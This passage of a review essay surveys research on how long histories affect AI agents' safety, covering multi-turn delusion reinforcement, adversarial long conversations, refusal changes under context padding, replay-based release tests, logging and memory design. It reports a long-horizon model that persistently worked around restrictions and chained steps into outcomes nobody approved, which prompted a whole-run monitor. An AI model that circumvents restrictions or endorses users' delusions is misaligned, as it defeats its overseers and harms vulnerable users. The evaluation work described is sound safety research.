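How much safety really changes with history is harder to establish. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, studied chatbots that come to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. They simulated nine users in three 12-turn conversations each, 27 in total. The chatbot received periodic grounding prompts in one condition, a one-time safety persona in another, and no intervention in the third. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot confirmed the belief.

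Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did about as well as the one-time persona, with a difference of 0.03 points. The p-value for the main result was 0.0078, which is 4 of the 512 possible sign combinations for nine differences. A value that low means grounding helped with at least eight of the nine users.

The effect is therefore consistent within this group, but nine invented users can't show how common the problem is among real ones. Even in a random sample of nine real users, there's a 39% chance that a problem affecting one user in ten wouldn't appear. The judges may also have recognised which condition a conversation came from, since a classifier could identify it from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The main comparison is between conversations of equal length, so it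 shows that reminders help, but not that a longer history makes a chatbot less safe. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems* presents the same pilot, so it isn't a replication.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated user's worsening psychotic beliefs. Four people rated the 449 replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the messages as a possible clinical problem on day 3 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 21, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never did. A two-week test would not have shown this difference between Opus 4.1 and Gemini. However, the messages also grew more alarming, so Opus 4.1 may have reacted to the day 21 message rather than to the 20 before it.

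Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of context directly in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. According to 404 Media, they tested models at the first message, after 50 turns, and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worst on safety.

Failures also rise as conversations get longer in tests with hostile users. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed sampled conversations to turn 101, by which point the share of safe responses from one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had fallen to 15%. The researchers caution that their results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found that GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% with one turn allowed to 22% over the full task, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 12% to 41%.

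More turns also mean more chances to fail. An agent with no memory and a 5% risk of failure per turn would fail at least once in 23% of five-turn runs. *BLINDSPOT* compared its simulated user with one that couldn't see the agent's replies, and the one that could caused more failures with every model. Repetition therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result shows that the attacker can adapt, but the agent's own memory might play no part.

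Context length alone can raise or lower an agent's refusal rate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests for agents with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper gives two figures for the lower rate, 10% and half the starting level. At that length Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so refusing less didn't make it more dangerous. A long-context safety test therefore needs a matching set of harmless tasks.

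### Failures that earlier tests missed

Developers have seen the same problem in their own systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models would stop at a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around it, in one case for an hour. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together produced a result nobody would have approved.

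An agent that never gives up may behave the same way after any history, so persistence is different from unintended history-dependence. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. Persistence and forgetting would both be hard to see in a short test. OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. It published no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each change helped.

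### A release test built from real histories

Developers can start a test from histories that users and agents have already produced. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their data covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

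The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a misbehaviour's rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The method was less useful when rates changed little, and for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for a fault that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which mattered more than the use of an older model's conversations.

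The replayed history still contains the older model's replies, and the new model adds only one reply. This tests how the new model handles an inherited history, but it would miss habits the model builds up through its own actions. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early trials, but for agents it seems safer to let the new model continue for many steps and to add histories from its own long trial runs. Results should be broken down by step and session, because an average can hide a fault that appears only late. A tester can then rerun each failure with an empty context and with swapped histories to see whether the history contributed.

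Agents also act on files and services that have changed since the original run. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network access. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids. However, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a different judge might notice more.

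### What to log

Reproducing one fault takes a fuller record than most chat transcripts contain:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact input at each step, with system prompt, summaries and hidden tags | The visible conversation may omit text that affected the action |
| Stored notes at the time, and which of them the agent retrieved | Later sessions may have rewritten them |
| Tool calls and responses, code version and unsaved or untracked files | The environment can carry history too |
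| The date, elapsed time and any budget indicator | The agent may have acted on them |
| Model and harness versions, sampling settings, and any hidden state | The same text can lead to different probabilities in another system |

Rerunning an agent from a complete log may not reproduce a failure. If an agent misbehaves 2% of the time after a given history, a tester needs about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. OpenAI similarly warns that its own replays may differ from the original runs because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

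Logs like these also hold everything the user typed. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. These steps protect users' privacy but leave some kinds of history untested.

### Five ways to limit history

| Design | What it removes | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset between tasks | Context, hidden state and apparent budget use | Notes, changed files, and everything within the task | Users have to repeat themselves |
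| Keep only the last k steps | Direct access to older steps | Recent steps, notes, files, and effects passed along from step to step | Old facts that the task needs |
| Compaction | Details that the summary omits | Whatever the summary keeps, including its mistakes | Lost restrictions, and an extra model call |
| Clear old tool results | Old web pages, file contents and outputs | The agent's own messages and its conclusions from those results | Repeated tool calls |
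| Explicit memory of named facts | Past events that have no record | The records, and traces visible in the present | Designers must define each fact |

Resetting an agent between tasks works well when the tasks are unrelated, such as sorting separate support tickets. It doesn't stop the earlier steps of a long task from affecting what the agent does at step 150. Somebody also has to decide where one task ends, which is unclear when a user moves from booking a flight to booking a hotel for the same trip.

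Limiting an agent to a window of recent history does not always stop older events from affecting it. A driving agent that brakes because it braked a moment ago can keep braking long after the event that first made it brake has left the window. The limit can also cause a sudden change of behaviour when an important instruction leaves the window.

Compaction has a similar weakness, since the summaries described earlier often dropped restrictions. An easy precaution is to store the user's restrictions word for word outside the summary and reinsert them after each compaction.

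Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a more selective tool, which clears old tool calls and results as the context approaches its limit. On Anthropic's internal search tasks, clearing improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when combined with a file-based memory. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84%. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure whether old material still influences the agent. The file-based memory also persists between conversations, so it can carry history into later ones even though clearing removes some from the current context.

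The agent's own messages stay in place and also affect its performance. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks in pieces over several messages, then replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". Average scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements as long as the originals, so the shorter context didn't explain the improvement.

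Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which the piecemeal version had scored worse than the full task, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Luck probably accounts for part of this, since each conversation had about six replies to replace, and most replacements changed nothing. The result favours removing particular messages over removing them all. But they found the harmful messages by trying each in turn and checking the score, which a deployed agent can't do.

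### Memory of named facts

The robot memory in *ECoMEM* turns the problem round by specifying what to keep. A component called the Writer uses fixed rules and pretrained vision models to produce records, for example that a certain cube is inside a certain box. The instruction determines which kinds of fact it tracks. Its update rules are explicit:

- A state needs repeated evidence, and losing sight of an object doesn't erase its last known place.
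- An event enters the memory once, however many frames show it.
- A count is the number of distinct recorded events.
- An ordered step counts as complete only after the steps before it.

A learned component, the Reader, converts the records into input for the policy. Training changes how the robot uses the records but can't change what they contain.

This design comes close to writing down φ, because a past event that has no record can't affect the policy through its memory. But each record includes its age and a confidence level, so elapsed time can still affect the robot. The policy may also respond to a legitimate record in a way nobody intended.

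*ECoMEM* succeeded 82.4% of the time on 16 simulated tasks that require memory, compared with 44.5% for the best competing policy and 17.9% for a policy without memory. Giving the policy without memory its past actions raised its success only to 19.7%. On real robots, *ECoMEM* succeeded in 68 of 79 trials, compared with 5 of 58 for a policy without memory.

In one experiment with irrelevant history, the researchers left the policy unchanged but had the Writer record every kind of fact it could recognise. Success fell from 84% to 42% on one task and from 64% to 8% on another, even though the records still contained the necessary facts. The policy had trained only on selected records, so distribution shift may explain much of the drop, but the extra facts about the past still made the robot fail more often.

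The drawback is that designers have to anticipate what will matter. A bean-scooping task needed a new type of record. When the Writer attached records to the wrong objects, success on one task fell from 72% to 2%. Rules may also be harder to write outside robotics, because a program can check whether a gripper holds a cube more easily than it can tell whether a user has withdrawn a permission.

### Which decisions should read which parts of the past

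Removing all memory would be a mistake, because some tasks need it. *MEMBODIED* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot policy a learned memory of fixed size and a compressed copy of the first image in each episode. Average success on five tasks that need memory rose from 6.4% to 50.0%. A policy that instead received a series of past frames reached 14.8%.

Memory helped mostly at a few decisions. In one task, the robot moves a block, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. Pala and colleagues compared 50 pairs of runs by hand. Both policies moved the block and pressed the button every time, but the policy without memory then chose the wrong pad in 37 runs, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. On a standard set of fully observed tasks, memory made little difference on average (95.1% against 94.2%), although it helped with the longest ones.

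If only some decisions need the past, designers can choose which parts of it each decision uses. A travel assistant can reasonably use everything it knows about the user's tastes to choose a hotel. To pay for the room, it needs a permission that states the purpose, the amount and an expiry date. A separate model call could handle the payment and see only this permission and the proposed purchase. The rest of the history could still influence which purchase the assistant proposes, but the assistant could no longer treat a friendly conversation as consent to pay.

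Safety decisions also need some history. *DailySafe* (2026) edited one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations to add or remove a danger, keeping the final request the same. In one case, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17.2% of trials with the danger and 85.0% without it. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%, though Opus 5.5 was also the judge. A safety check that read only the final message could not have told the two versions apart. The check should use earlier facts such as the vehicle's height, but it does not need the number of requests the model has already refused.

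A monitor may need more of the history than the agent it monitors does. OpenAI's monitor reads the entire run because the faults it is meant to detect lie in the sequence of actions.

### Different treatment for different users

Suppose two customers ask a shop's AI assistant for the same refund. It refunds one immediately but asks the other for photographs, because a note in its memory from an argument last year describes her as difficult. Neither customer sees the other's conversation, so neither has reason to suspect that history affected the decision. The shop may not know either if it logs only the assistant's replies.

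Some of this difference may be intended, for example if the second customer has made false claims before. To find out, the shop could run the same request with many customers' stored notes and look for differences that its refund policy doesn't justify. It could also show customers which notes the assistant used and let them correct a note or ask again without it. The second answer might differ by chance, so a customer would learn more from reading the note than from asking again once.
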